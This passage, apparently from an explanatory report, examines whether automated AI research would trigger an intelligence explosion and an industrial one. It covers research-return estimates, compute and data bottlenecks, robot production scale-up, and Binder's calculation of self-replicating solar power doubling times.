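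The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace when AI first replaces human researchers. That jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, expert-level AI no more expensive to run than today's could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

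The value of r is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval includes values below one. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. The starting pace is also uncertain. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Starting from that pace would turn a year and a half into nearly three years.

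Tadepalli also objects that models of this kind imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could, then running more copies of a mediocre AI achieves little, while making the AI more capable achieves more than the equation allows, so the error could go in either direction.

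If the doublings never stopped, infinitely many would occur within about 19 months, and software would become infinitely good. This is impossible, so r must eventually fall below one, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

### Chips, data and training time

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes computing power. Whitfill and Wu found contradictory evidence on whether clever thinking can replace these experiments. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient software would reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but the largest models, and therefore the experiments, would grow just as fast.

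*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works out how far unlimited thinking could go with a fixed supply of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing is 0.83, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, though that would still fit a year of progress at today's pace into 12 days. If thinking and computing have equal weight, the same formula gives a limit of 5 at an elasticity of 0.7 and 2 at 0.5, the value Jones uses for research. In another version, Ho and Whitfill assume an elasticity of one and give computing about two thirds of the weight in research. This cuts the returns to extra researchers by about two thirds, to below one.

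Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI can make up for this by learning from its own attempts, but only where the results come quickly.

Large training runs can take three months or more. If the field moved ten times as fast as it does today, it would make as much progress during a three-month run as it now makes in two and a half years. Companies could keep improving a finished model instead of starting again, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. There is no direct evidence on how much either would help.

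### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

Some tasks may also resist automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a feedback loop between research fields that help one another, as better chips help software researchers. Higher output creates a second loop by paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

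Progress in several fields together can accelerate even when progress in each alone would slow down. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality times chip quality. The two values of r then add. If each is 0.6, progress in either field alone would slow down, but the sum is 1.2, so progress in the two together accelerates.

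Davidson and colleagues ran what they call a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress. They find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

Jones's model gives an idea of how fast AI must take over people's tasks to keep software progress from slowing. With θ = −1, unlimited machine work and a fixed number of people, halving the share of tasks that people do quadruples research effort. If r is 1.39, effort has to rise by 65% each time software doubles in quality to keep progress steady. AI must therefore take over 22% of people's remaining tasks with each doubling, and progress accelerates if it takes over more. With a doubling every 4.5 months, the human share has to fall by nearly half in the first year, and faster once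 progress speeds up.

Tadepalli estimates that the human share of AI research falls by more than 90% a year, a rate that would easily meet this condition. Machines have taken over tasks in the whole economy at 1.7% a year, which is too slow to meet it and is largely why Jones and Tonetti predict such a slow acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggest that even the loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

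Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that a feedback loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and technology, and 80% for making more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. Making more chips, the likeliest loop, is also the most physical because it requires new factories.

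Even explosive progress in AI research might not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as raising scores on AI research tests, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. An AI could become extremely good at making AI training more efficient without learning to run a chemical plant.

### People working under AI direction

Until there are enough capable robots, AI could direct human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI watches and advises each of them. It estimates that better individual work could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and moving people from desk jobs to physical work could double it again. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains give about ten times today's output.

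Forethought calls this a rough note. The tenfold figure is probably too high. The best firms produce more partly because they have better workers and machines, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of that advantage twice. AI advice also cannot give every firm the best firm's equipment.

Technicians and support staff make up about a third of research workers in American companies. If AI did everything the researchers do now and all of them moved to hands-on laboratory work, roughly three times as many people would be doing the remaining work. Multiplying this gain by Jones's speed-ups would count much of it twice, because a laboratory in his model already spends what it saves on the tasks people still do.

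The new laboratory workers would also need training, and each extra chemist would need a glovebox to work in. AI advice did not make novices significantly better at laboratory tasks in the 2025 trial, although a theoretical chemist would start with more knowledge than those volunteers.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies the same idea to production. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can take it on, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Binder expects AI to have automated the last task by then. The 20-fold figure assumes that every task takes the same amount of labour and that anyone can do the last one. If the last task is furnace repair, for example, output will stall until more repairers are trained.

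### Robots that build robots

A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as its training ends, but somebody has to build every robot. Once robots can build more robots and the factories that make them, their number could grow without more human workers.

Forethought estimates the speed in two ways. American manufacturers' annual output is worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If all of that output were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in two years, or perhaps in one with better management by AI. In the second estimate, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly raises this to between one and two years, and doing without human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

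Binder calculates how fast the American economy could copy itself if robots did all the work, using government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The automated economy would double its output in about a year if it reinvested everything, or in 20 months if it reinvested half. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be no workers to staff extra factories.

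| What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots (Forethought) | About a year | Robots as able as people, cheap AI to direct them, today's physical technology |
| Output of a fully automated economy (Binder) | About a year, or under two with construction delays | Production methods of 2017, nearly everything reinvested |
| Electricity supply at the start of the build-out (Binder) | About four years, then two | The AI exists, but most of the robots and factories do not |

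The agreement between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder with suggesting one of its methods. Raw materials matter little to Binder's result because mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil, however, would run out once the economy had grown several times larger.

Both estimates assume capable robots. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, must already have the spatial reasoning and physical prediction that a robot needs. This is plausible for planning a movement but less convincing for tasks that depend on touch, such as feeling a thread catch. Robots in 2025 still failed at most long household tasks.

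Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, ask what ordinary managers and workers could achieve if robots suddenly became useful. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and had been doubling production every six months. Most of the robots went to buyers who wanted them for research or publicity. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest part is the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

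If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think producers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate excludes robots building robots, which would matter only after the first few waves of production.

Billions of people do physical work, so even ten million robots a year would take a long time to replace most of them. Research needs far fewer robots, since American companies employ about 500,000 research technicians, and one year's output at the bottom of the range would be three times that. If the robots were skilled enough and laboratories could outbid warehouses for them, research might get its robots many years before the rest of the economy.

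Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. In the American economy, costs have halved about once for every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern and their number doubled every year at first, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take 18 months. For some chemicals and energy technologies, production had to double up to ten times before costs halved. If robot costs fell that slowly, growth in the number of robots would hardly accelerate.

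### Research aimed at the slowest task

AI could also work on whichever task most limits the pace of research. In Jones's model, once thinking is unlimited, more of it adds nothing, but doubling the pace of all the remaining tasks doubles the pace of research. An AI whose only goal was faster research would therefore work on better grippers and sensors and faster tests.

Whether AI can remove a limit depends on why the task is slow. Some limits come from how people work. Factories need dexterous hands partly because engineers designed their tools for people, and Binder expects engineers to mount tools directly on robotic arms instead. Other limits have persisted despite determined research. According to his *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy physically possible, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.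 Titanium makers still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

Removing one limit also leaves growth constrained by the next. With present production methods and factories running at full capacity, Binder's fastest possible automated economy doubles in about seven months. Energy production is its tightest constraint. If energy were free, the doubling time would fall only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. For much faster growth, AI would have to improve many industries at once.

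### Is research the right place to look?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, think the two-step argument overrates research. American output per hour grew by 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they estimate that research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that. They attribute about half of the growth to investment in buildings and equipment, and the rest to sources such as better management and practical experience.

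On these figures, making research ten times as productive would raise growth from 1.9% to about 5.5% a year, if the gain were proportional and nothing else changed. That would be extraordinary by historical standards. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research alone could add at least a few percentage points to growth, but they claim that automating ordinary work throughout the economy would add more. Their claim holds up fairly well even if the data understate research's contribution. If all growth in total factor productivity came from research, a 1% increase in research spending would eventually raise output by about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour.

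Their prediction about the order of events has been less accurate. They expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. But AI made dramatic progress in mathematics and AI research while still failing at most freelance projects. The prediction may still prove right for laboratory science, where many tasks involve handling tissue and toxic chemicals.

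*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* contrasts Erdil and Barnett's view with the usual story of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one. Both views involve broad automation, since in an industrial explosion robots take over mining, construction and manufacturing. They differ mainly on whether a burst of AI research has to come first.

### How hard is a particular technology?

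Arguments about the second step often end with a list of marvels. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, has suggested that superhuman AIs might develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce very capable AI, but points out that hardly anyone has estimated how hard such technologies are to develop. It proposes three steps:

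1. Pick one technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long the AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Epoch AI argues that an estimate for human-level AI is useful despite the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Its reasoning is that if a billion AIs as good as human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The estimate gives only an upper limit on how long the smarter AIs would take, and they might succeed even if the human-level ones would fail.

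The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's work on solar power, which fits the same three steps.

The system delivers power steadily to users 1,000 km away and stores energy for the night. Its parts have to last only one year instead of the usual 25, so they need much less material.

This scenario assumes that AI directs abundant robot labour and that the factories stand close together. It also assumes that engineers have had the equivalent of decades to improve the design, but cannot build things atom by atom. The panels in this scenario use perovskites, crystals that absorb light in very thin layers but that manufacturers do not yet use on a large scale.

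For each watt of steady power, it takes an estimated 0.15 megajoules of energy to make the panel, 0.57 to make the cables and other electrical equipment, and 0.17 to make the storage, or about 0.90 in total. One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about 10.4 days. Large installations of today's silicon panels take roughly a year.

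Building the factories takes energy too. The faster the system grows, the younger its factories are on average, and the less each has produced to repay the energy that went into it. Binder's figures give a growth rate per day, g, that satisfies

g · (10.4 + 154 · g) = 1

The solution is about 0.054, which means a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Even if every link in the supply chain added 12 days of transport, the doubling time would stay at about a month or less.

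Material shortages would soon force changes to the design. A system supplying 100 terawatts, between five and six times the world's present power, would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. At 16 days per doubling, growing from today's level to that size would take about six weeks. Seawater could provide more iodine at a higher cost, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Copper would run short much later.

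The result shows how fast the system could spread once it had been developed, but not how long development would take, because the decades of engineering are among the assumptions. Testing whether a panel survives a year outdoors takes a year, unless engineers can rely on faster ageing tests, so three successive designs could take three years. But a builder might install untested panels and learn from the failures, since a panel that failed after two months would already have produced several times the energy used to make it.

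Robots and computer chips might limit growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. Binder considers this plausible but finds their growth much harder than energy's to calculate from basic physics.
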